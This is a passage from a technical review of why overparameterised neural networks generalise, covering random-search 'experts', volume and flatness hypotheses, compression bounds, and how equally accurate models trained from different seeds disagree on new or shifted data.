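Dufour and colleagues also found that, on Countdown, the best single altered copy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct beat the original by 11 points on the 200 examples used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. The selected copies averaged 69.7% on new examples, and random copies 69.4%. The selected copies' weight changes were no more alike in direction than those of random copies. For this model and task, copies looked like experts mostly because of luck on the selection examples.

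RandOpt's success doesn't show that there is a thicket of experts, because a frozen network with noisy outputs succeeds equally well. This result doesn't refute the measurements of solution density, which involved no voting and found that density grew with model size. Dufour and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola tested up to 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues also say that useful structure may exist near pretrained weights.

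Their theoretical argument is also limited. For small noise, the change in the output scores is approximately linear in the change in the weights. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, which they used in most of their experiments, this approximation predicted 89.7% of the changes in the top-scoring token, but this fell to 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where the approximation is poor. Even when the linear approximation is accurate, the score changes can depend on the input, and a fixed bias per token can't capture that dependence.

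### Wide regions as an explanation

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, suggest why random noise sometimes produces a real improvement. They trained LoRA adapters on 18 language models and split the vector that each adapter adds inside the network into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varies with the input. On 17 tasks, the average alone kept 85% of the adapter's gain.

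They then trained only a constant vector for each layer, which is added to the model's internal state. This "shift adapter" averaged 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for LoRA at rank 8 and 62.0% for the original models. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it has about 40,000 trainable numbers, while LoRA has 9.2 million. Because the vector is the same for every question, any difference in how the model processes different questions must come from the frozen network.

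Gröger and colleagues next measured how precise the shift has to be. They lengthened, shortened and rotated trained shifts for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language. Typically, at least half the gain remained at 0.61 to 1.86 times the trained length, and at rotations of up to 50 degrees. They propose that random noise in the weights produces an expert when it happens to move the model into a region where much of the gain remains, which is more likely when the region is wide.

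To test this, they repeated the random search with 300 noisy copies and checked the best 20 individually on new examples, without a vote. No combination of model and behaviour had an expert in the narrowest quarter of regions, compared with 17% in the widest quarter. Among the eight models with at least one expert, the rank correlation between a region's width and the share of experts was 0.43.

This is evidence that some individual experts exist, and using separate examples guards against the lucky selection that Dufour and colleagues found. But 83% of the widest regions still had no experts. The widths also describe shifts in the network's internal state, while the noise was added to its weights. Wider regions tended to belong to behaviours that the shift adapter produced more reliably, so width may partly reflect how easy a behaviour is to produce.

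Removing the average part of an adapter still left 61% of the gain on the 17 tasks, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. The average part and the remainder can each produce much of the improvement, so the success of a constant shift doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning works by adding a constant shift.

### A small update to a large network

Li and colleagues' 750 numbers almost completely describe a digit classifier. The starting weights and the directions are random, so they can be regenerated from two seeds, and the whole network fits in 3.2 kilobytes. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which no seed can regenerate. Morris and colleagues' 26 bytes are therefore useless without the 7.6 billion weights they modify, which take up about 15 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

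In Gröger and colleagues' experiments on OLMo-2-7B, the success of a small update depended heavily on the pretrained weights. They tested published checkpoints from throughout the model's training. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, shift adapters could make the model answer in only 7 or 8 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, while LoRA, which trains far more parameters, worked for 40 to 42. After 105 billion tokens, shift adapters worked for 38 to 41. The adapters were the same size both times, so the improvement came from the additional pretraining.

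The size of an update also doesn't measure the size of the network, since both Aghajanyan and colleagues and Morris and colleagues found that larger models tend to need fewer trained numbers. A low-rank update doesn't imply that the pretrained matrix W has low rank either. If W is a full-rank 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, adding a rank-8 update leaves a matrix of rank at least 4,088. Replacing W itself with a product of thin matrices is a separate compression method, and the success of LoRA doesn't show that this replacement would preserve what the network does.

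## Does redundancy explain why large networks generalise?

Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network had enough parameters to memorise 50,000 random labels, yet it reached 85.75% test accuracy after training on the true labels. Other settings of its weights also fit the true labels but fail on new images, and training didn't end up at one of those. More parameters allow more of these bad settings, but larger networks usually do better on new data.

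### Double descent

In many models, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the number of parameters grows. This pattern is called double descent, and it appears in linear regression as well as in neural networks. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data. The textbook expectation is a U shape without the second fall, in which error falls while the model is too simple and rises once it has enough freedom to fit noise.

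At the threshold, a model may have only one way to fit the data, even if it is a bad one. Suppose the right answer is always 0, but noise has given the only training example the label 1. If the example's input is 0.1 and the model has one weight, that weight must be 10, so the model outputs 10 on a new input of 1. If the model has a second weight and the example has a second input value of 1, gradient descent from zero reaches weights of about (0.10, 0.99), the smallest weights that fit the example. The model then outputs about 1.1 on the new input (1, 1).

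The spare weight made a better solution available, but the weights (10, 0) also fit and still give 10, so something must favour the good solution over the bad one. Researchers have investigated whether this is the volume of the good solutions, their flatness, averaging between neurons, or how few bits it takes to describe the trained network.

### Do good solutions fill more of weight space?

According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so one chosen at random probably would too.

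A small network shows how this could happen. Let the output be u·x₁ + v·x₂, where u and v are each the product of two weights, and every weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The only training example has input (1, 0) and correct output 1. It forces u to be 1 and leaves v open. But a product of two such weights is 0 in five cases out of nine, so a random network that fits the example ignores x₂ with probability 5/9. If v were a single weight, the probability would be 1/3, and if it were a product of three weights, 19/27. The redundant weights create a preference for ignoring an input that the data gave no reason to use. (If x₂ does matter, this preference is harmful.)

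Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, looked for the same preference in ordinary networks. They build on earlier work by Valle-Pérez and others, which found that untrained networks with random weights are strongly biased towards simple functions. For each function f, they compared two probabilities:

- the probability that random weights give f, if we keep only the networks that fit the training data;
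- the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ends at f.

They used tasks with two classes and identified each function by the labels it gave to a fixed test set. They estimated the second probability by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counting how often each set of labels appeared. They couldn't estimate the first probability by direct sampling, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a random network exactly only when the network's layers are infinitely wide.

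The two probabilities agreed well for several architectures, datasets and optimisers. The first varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions and was highest for simple functions with low test error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of generalisation and the optimiser a secondary one. The main weakness is that the infinite-width approximation may not hold for networks of practical size. Counting also detects only functions that training reaches fairly often, so the agreement covers only the most likely functions.

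### The chance of drawing a trained language model at random

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured volume around trained networks. Starting from the trained weights, they moved in a random direction until the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the original ones reached 0.01 nats. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They repeated this for many directions and converted the distances into a volume.

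For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate that randomly initialised weights would land in this region with probability 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). This probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits per parameter, which is more than the weights take up when stored at 32 bits each. Counting the reordered copies of the network would hardly change the estimate, because reordering a layer of 512 neurons multiplies the probability by only about 10^1,166.

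Volumes in so many dimensions are very hard to estimate. If the region extended 1% further in every direction, its volume would be about 10^134,000 times larger. Most random directions also miss the few in which the region extends furthest, so a simple average underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are.

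The tiny probability is not evidence against the volume hypothesis, which is about relative volumes. A more relevant experiment compared the volumes of two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters. One was "poisoned", meaning it was trained to fit the training images but do badly on a separate poison set. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training but the smaller one by the end, as the hypothesis predicts. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on the validation images also diverged strongly from its performance on the poison set. This links volume to generalisation in a network trained to generalise badly, but doesn't show that ordinary training finds solutions in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose think the strict version of that claim is probably false.

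### A proof for random networks

Madhow and Wang (2026) prove in *Deep lifts* that random networks can generalise. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all the bounded settings that fit the training data. They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could produce the right answers.

A great many settings of the large network's weights make it compute the same function as the small one. Suppose the small network has width w = 10, the large one has width W = 1,000, and both have D = 10 layers. In a typical layer of the large network, ten neurons reproduce the small network, and their 10,000 incoming weights must stay close to particular values. The other 990 neurons can have almost any incoming weights, as long as the ten neurons in the next layer give their outputs near-zero weight. Only about 1% of the layer's million weights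 are constrained, or roughly wWD = 100,000 in the whole network.

If each constrained weight must lie within a fraction 1/q of its range, good networks fill at least a share q^(−wWD) of weight space. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of all inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−tn). Networks with an error rate above about wWD·log(q)/n are therefore a small minority of those that fit the data. This bound grows with W rather than with W², so adding spare neurons raises it relatively little.

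The guarantee is still far too loose for real networks. With d = 2, ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula in Madhow and Wang's theorem allows log q to be as high as 49. The guarantee then requires nearly 5 million examples, and a further constant increases that number. When a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound grows like W·ε, so at W = 1,000 it is useless unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

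The argument shows that redundancy could matter through the weights that a simpler function leaves unconstrained, since these create the preference for simple functions. Reordering neurons and rescaling weights can't create it, because they give every network without spare neurons the same number of reordered copies and the same freedom to rescale.

### How much does the optimiser matter?

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis replaces the optimiser with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a network fits every training example. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2023) reported that, with few training examples, guess and check had test accuracy comparable to SGD's. The number of examples has to be small because random answers match 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion.

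*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this result to the starting weights. Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 small convolutional networks from SGD and 2,000 from guess and check, all of which correctly separated 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%.

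Large starting weights give large output scores, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies all 16 images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish and training stops early. Guess and check isn't affected, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which class scores highest in these networks. Peleg and Hein also found that widening the networks helped SGD but did little for guess and check, while deepening them hurt both methods to a similar extent. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture.

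*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent matters for generalisation in one simplified setting, matrix factorisation, where the product of several weight matrices has to reproduce a matrix from incomplete measurements. For example, if the first row of a 2 × 2 matrix is (1, 2), the second row starts with 3, and the rows are known to be proportional, the missing entry is 6. Without the proportionality, any number would fit.

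They prove that guess and check gets worse as the factorisation becomes wider, until it does no better than picking a random network without using the measurements. Each entry of the product is then a sum of many random terms, and the entries become nearly independent, so knowing three of them doesn't help predict the fourth. Gradient descent is known to find good solutions in such cases. By contrast, Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect, for networks with no activation function and suitably normalised random weights. A long product of random matrices tends to stretch one direction far more than the others, which makes the rows nearly proportional.

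So the answer may depend on the shape of the network. It may also depend on the amount of data, as Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko argue in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026). They noticed that the negative results came from experiments with at most 32 training examples, whereas Yang and others used much more data and found that typical random solutions often did as well as SGD or better. To test training sets of sizes in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1 and sampled them with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics.

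The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It favours moves to combinations that appear rare, so it visits all combinations about equally often and the estimate improves. The estimate then shows the most common test accuracy among the networks that fit all the training data. The longest run took 645 hours. The table gives test accuracy for the base network, which has 75,958 weights. The two gradient columns differ in whether each step uses all the training images or a small batch. Fashion-MNIST contains clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST.

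| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The advantage of gradient training shrinks from 25–30 points with 30 images to 7–14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues think this resolves the conflict. In their view, the optimiser is essential when data are scarce, and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. However, the advantage grew between 300 and 600 images in four of the twelve comparisons across their three networks.

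Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes random sampling look better, because every method makes fewer errors with more data. With 30 MNIST images, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. But on Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. These are small networks with binary weights, and nobody has made the same measurement on a large network with ordinary weights.

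Other evidence for the volume hypothesis has similar limits. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), Zhang found that the largest-volume solutions of a small network had very high test accuracy, but the task was only to separate points on spirals. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang and colleagues trained an image classifier with eleven gradient methods and two methods that don't follow the gradient. All thirteen methods produced classifiers that generalised far better than a linear model. This rules out an explanation that depends on one special optimiser, but the optimisers could still differ considerably in how well their solutions generalise, because a linear model is a weak baseline for image classification.

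A typical random solution can differ from a trained one even when their test accuracy is equal. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise new, noisy examples. Networks sampled according to volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW dropped to about 75%.

### Are flat minima better?

Flatness is a local property related to volume. At a flat minimum, the loss rises slowly when the weights change, and many researchers have reported that flatter minima generalise better. One common explanation is that the weights at a flat minimum don't have to be very precise, so they hold less information about the training examples.

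Rescaling is a serious problem for this account. The earlier ReLU neuron, whose two weights must multiply to 6, has a curvature of 13 at (2, 3) and about 360,000 at (0.01, 600), but makes the same errors on new data at both points. Deng and colleagues credit Dinh and others (2017) with showing that, in general, rescaling can make the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian arbitrarily large without changing the function. Raw curvature therefore can't explain why a network generalises.

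Curvature might still help researchers compare networks trained in the same way, because training rarely produces such lopsided weights. Weight decay, for example, pushes a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights towards equal size. For the neuron above, equal weights would be about 2.45 each, which gives the lowest possible curvature, 12.

A more principled remedy is to change each weight in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 10% changes the product from 6 to 7.26, whether they start at (2, 3) or (0.01, 600), so the loss rises by the same 0.79. In 2023, Andriushchenko and others tested measures of this kind on image classifiers trained from scratch and on fine-tuned image and language models. The measures didn't correlate well with generalisation. They tended to correlate with training settings such as the learning rate, which were associated with better generalisation in some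 experiments and worse in others.

To remove the scale of the weights, Peleg and Hein instead divided the difference between the two class scores by how steeply that difference can change with the input. The result measures how safely a network classifies an example, not how flat its minimum is. When they stopped SGD after one pass over the data, the resulting networks had normalised losses in the same range as guess-and-check networks. The SGD networks were still more accurate on average than guess-and-check networks with a similar normalised loss, so this measure also leaves out something that affects generalisation.

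Even the flattest networks can also fail to generalise. Theorists have proved that, on a task where the answer is the XOR of two inputs (true when exactly one of them is true), every flattest two-layer ReLU network without biases generalises. If the neurons have biases, at least one flattest network gets every unseen input wrong.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used ordinary training to fit networks to 1%, 10% and 100% of MNIST, then measured each network's loss on the 1% sample. All three networks were at minima of that loss, and the one trained on all the data was the most accurate on test images. Yet training on the 1% sample never found a solution like it, apparently because the region around it is much smaller than the region around the less accurate solution that training did find. With more data, the less accurate solution stops being a minimum and the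 region around the better one becomes relatively large. So volume may well help determine which solution training finds, but with little data the largest region isn't the one that generalises best. This fits Pakman and colleagues' results, in which random sampling did worst on the smallest training sets.

### Averaging over repeated neurons

Redundancy might also help within a single network, if spare neurons repeat useful features and their errors cancel. If k neurons each encode the same feature plus independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √k, so averaging four neurons halves it.

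Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, tested this in wide convolutional image classifiers. The experiment used the last hidden layer, whose neurons feed the output scores:

1. Find the smallest width at which a network can fit all its training data, called the interpolation width.
2. Train a much wider network.
3. Pick random subsets of its last-layer neurons and classify images from each subset alone.
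4. Measure how the errors depend on the size of the subset.

Subsets larger than the interpolation width could fit the whole training set alone, so each held all the features the task needed. Above that width, test error fell with subset size k at a rate compatible with 1/√k, the rate for independent noise. Below it, error fell faster, as expected if larger subsets were still gaining new features. The subsets' error also fell with width in much the same way as the error of complete networks trained at those widths.

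This account explains why test error keeps falling after the second descent begins, and why extra neurons needn't fit extra noise. But repeated neurons appeared only when training used regularisation and reached zero training error, so width alone doesn't produce them. In Ito and colleagues' very wide networks, trained with strong weight decay, most neurons seemed almost inactive instead. Spare neurons can apparently either repeat each other or become almost inactive, depending on training.

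Averaging also can't remove errors that the neurons share. If a fifth of each neuron's noise variance is common to the whole group, averaging any number of neurons leaves at least that fifth. A network that classifies fish by the water around them would still do so even if a thousand neurons detected the water. Doimo's result therefore helps explain the benefit of width once a network has learned useful features, but it doesn't explain why the network learned those features.

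### Guarantees from compression

If a network can be described in few bits, there is a mathematical limit on how much worse it can do on new data. For a network that takes C bits to describe, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training examples. For a network chosen before anyone sees the data, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). At most 2^C networks have descriptions of C bits, so the probability that any of them has such a gap is at most 2^C·e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula.

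With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, a 10-bit description adds about one percentage point to the error bound, a 5,000-bit description adds about 19, and a 128-million-bit description adds 2,980. The guarantee is useless above about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes), because the bound then exceeds 100%.

This approach avoids the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues' experiment created for classical theory. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that memorises them can't have a description short enough for a useful guarantee. A network of the same architecture that has learned real structure might have a short enough description.

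The rules for turning bits into networks must be fixed before training, because the proof relies on a short list of candidate networks drawn up in advance. If the rules could be chosen afterwards, anyone could assign the finished network a one-bit description and claim a nearly perfect guarantee.

A compression bound also applies only to the exact network that the bits describe. Li and colleagues' digit classifier, trained in a random subspace, is an easy case because its 3.2 kilobytes reproduce it exactly. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the formula adds 38 percentage points to its training error. Storing its 750 numbers in 8 bits each would reduce this to 19 points, but the bound would then apply to the rounded network, whose training error might be higher.

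Ordinary networks have no such short description, so researchers compress them first. Arora and others developed this approach for deep networks in 2018. Their bound applies to the compressed network, not the original trained network. If compression changes the network's outputs, the guarantee doesn't apply to the original.

Lotfi and others extended the approach to language models in two papers in 2024. In the first, they trained GPT-2-sized models with heavily restricted weights, using a method much like a random subspace combined with LoRA. The bound applies to these restricted models' average loss on new documents, but the restriction was severe enough that the models produced poor text. The second paper counts tokens instead of documents, which makes n far larger and allows much milder compression, including quantisation. It gives informative bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter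 LLaMA 2. These bounds apply to the compressed model's next-token predictions, averaged over contexts that already occur in the training text. They do not guarantee how well the model predicts entirely new documents or whether its answers are true.

For fine-tuning, if the pretrained weights are fixed in advance, the description length only has to include the update. Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. GSM8K has roughly 7,500 training problems, so the bound would be about 10 percentage points above the training error. It holds only if those problems did not influence the choice of pretrained weights, which is uncertain for Qwen. It also would not explain why pretraining worked.

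### Counting equivalent networks once

A similar guarantee, which doesn't require compressing any particular network, uses a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate a whole class. The base-2 logarithm of the covering number replaces C, with a small allowance for the approximation. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2024) lowered the covering number of fully connected networks by counting reordered copies of a network only once. Deng and colleagues added the saving from rescaling and extended the result to convolutional and residual networks.

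The improvement is tiny at realistic sample sizes. For the earlier network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, the two symmetries removed 0.2% of the powers of ten. With 50,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, this lowers the added error from 215.2 to 215.0 percentage points, and both figures are too large to be useful as guarantees.

A covering number also measures the size of the whole class of networks, including those that memorise random labels, so it can't explain why training on true labels finds a different kind of network. A useful guarantee has to depend on the particular network that training finds and on how much of the class's capacity that network leaves unused.

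## Do equally accurate networks behave alike on new data?

The two 95% classifiers in the first section could disagree on anything from 0 to 10% of cases, depending on how much their errors overlap. If the task has two classes and the errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large five times to classify sentences as positive or negative. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The runs averaged 95.7% accuracy, and pairs of them disagreed on 1.9% of the sentences. At that accuracy, two runs could have disagreed on up to 8.5%.

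### Stable scores, unstable answers

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. Most of that spread came from testing on only 10,000 images. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be 0.03 points on an unlimited supply of similar images, so the runs were almost equally accurate.

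The networks differed much more in their answers to individual images than in their overall accuracy. On one test image 36.2% of the networks were right, and on another 60.7% were. 21.8% of the networks got both right, close to the 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% expected if the two results were independent. Each image is like a separate biased coin flip, so over thousands of images the networks get nearly the same number right.

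This suggests how often two runs should disagree. Suppose that, for every image in some group, 70% of runs answer "cat" and 30% "dog", and that 70% of the images show cats and the rest show dogs. A network is then wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and two networks disagree with the same probability. Jordan reports that Jiang and others (2021) used this kind of calibration to explain why the disagreement between two runs is often about equal to their error rate. Two classifiers that are 95% accurate would then disagree on about 5% of cases. The RoBERTa runs disagreed less than that, perhaps because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

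### Underspecification

Equally accurate networks can differ much more on data unlike their training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. For example, one of the earlier fish detectors relied on the shape and the other on the water, but both gave the same output on every image of a fish in water.

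A network can also fail because a flawed strategy gives the highest accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink markings around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The ink helped predict the labels, so the most accurate network had to use it, and retraining would reproduce the flaw. When the problem is underspecified, the flawed and sound strategies fit the data equally well, so the strategy a network learns can change from one training run to the next.

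Even a model with two parameters can be badly underspecified. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The settings β = 1.3, D = 1 and β = 0.4, D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3 per day, so early case counts can't distinguish them. In the standard epidemic model, infections peak at about 3% of the population with the first setting and 40% with the second.

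### Stress tests on photographs and retinas

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in large networks by training 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier, Big Transfer (BiT), from one pretrained checkpoint. They ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. Some used corrupted copies of the ImageNet test images, and another used ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

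| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, uncorrupted | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. If their scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 points apart. Accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted which networks would handle the corruptions well. But the amount of extra variation depends heavily on the stress test, and changes in brightness caused little.

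The medical case was a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies that differed only in the random initialisation used for fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used 287 photographs from a fifth. The chance that a model scored a diseased eye higher than a healthy one varied more between models on the fifth camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample didn't easily explain the difference (one-sided p = 0.007). For two of the models, predicted risks matched actual disease rates almost equally well on each familiar camera, but the match differed clearly between them on the new one. The test covered only ten models and one unfamiliar camera, but a clinic with that camera couldn't have used the ordinary test to choose between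 the models.

### One hundred versions of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a larger spread among language models. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, 100 times on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%.

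The stress test, HANS, contains sentence pairs on which word-matching fails. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy across the 100 runs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The average was 19%, so most runs usually followed the word-matching shortcut, though to varying degrees. On passive sentences, no run scored above 4%. Retraining with new seeds would therefore have shown that accuracy on swapped pairs varies between runs, but it would not have fixed the failure on passive sentences.

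The 2023 paper *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports that Juneja and others later grouped the same networks by mode connectivity. The groups were essentially the same as those from the stress test, with networks that used syntax in one low-loss region and networks that matched words in another. The runs shared their pretrained weights, so differences in neuron order are unlikely to explain the loss barrier between the regions. Here the barrier accompanied a difference in strategy, but the fish detectors show that two strategies can also exist without one.

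D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining. They pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, while accuracy on HANS and other stress tests depended on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed.

### Different decisions for the same person

Statisticians call the models within a chosen tolerance of the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If L is the loss and f* the best model, the set is

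R(ε) = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

If the best model is wrong on 5% of cases and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error rate of up to 6%. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that computing the whole set is generally intractable for neural networks. Researchers instead train many networks and keep those accurate enough to belong, so they find only the part of the set that their training procedures reach.

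A task has predictive multiplicity when models in this set give different predictions for the same case. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) credits Marx and others with two measures. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of the competing models, and discrepancy is the largest share that would change under any single one. Suppose a bank scores ten loan applicants and there are two competing models. One would reverse the decisions for Ann and Bob, and the other would reverse only the decision for Carla. The ambiguity is 30% and the discrepancy is 20%.

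McCoy and colleagues' results show how much measures of disagreement between runs can differ. On average, two of their runs disagreed on about 6.9% of the 9,815 ordinary test examples. But all 100 runs were right on only 6,526 examples and all were wrong on 526, so for the other 28%, whether the answer was correct depended on the run. Comparing a single pair of runs would miss most of these examples. However, in experiments on employment data, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a few models gave good estimates if they varied in their training data as well as their parameters.

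Equally accurate models can disagree most where prediction is hard. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), a baseline model that predicted whether defendants would be rearrested had a test error of 33.4%. Two models with that error rate could in principle disagree about two-thirds of the defendants. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) considers this kind of arbitrariness potentially harmful in medical and legal decisions but not bad in itself. An organisation can also look for an equally accurate model that discriminates less, a goal that *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes.

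### Does scale narrow the differences?

The best evidence on pretraining comes from small language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared models trained from ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent within each size, except for two runs at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training. But models trained from different seeds agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 25%, two models with κ = 0.5 give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. These models get many questions wrong, so they can disagree often even when they are equally accurate.

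*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared models trained from five of the seeds at each size, using the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. Early in training, the models became more alike as they learned word frequencies. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they became less alike as they began to use context, even though their loss kept falling. The larger models then slowly became more alike, but the smallest ended about as different as they had started. On rare words, the trained models differed more than the untrained ones.

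For networks with more than a billion parameters, researchers have mostly compared scores, usually over very few runs. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports how much scores on a set of benchmarks varied between training seeds. For two training datasets, the standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.56 points at 1.34 billion parameters, and 0.09 and 0.03 points at 3.33 billion. These are rough estimates because each setting had only three seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters still differed by up to 1.6 points on a grammar test.

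In one careful fine-tuning comparison, the larger model varied more between runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, the paraphrase test. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger, whose training was unstable. Runs can also differ more when the dataset is small or the task is hard. On COPA, a test of cause and effect with two choices per question, Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa runs averaged 73.2% accuracy but agreed on only 67.6% of answers. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so the networks were not equally accurate. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons over several seeds are rare for large models because of the cost.

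So larger models probably do become more alike in pretraining, at least in their average scores and on common words. The evidence comes from models far smaller than today's largest, and it doesn't support the same conclusion for fine-tuning.

### When the ordinary test is a good guide

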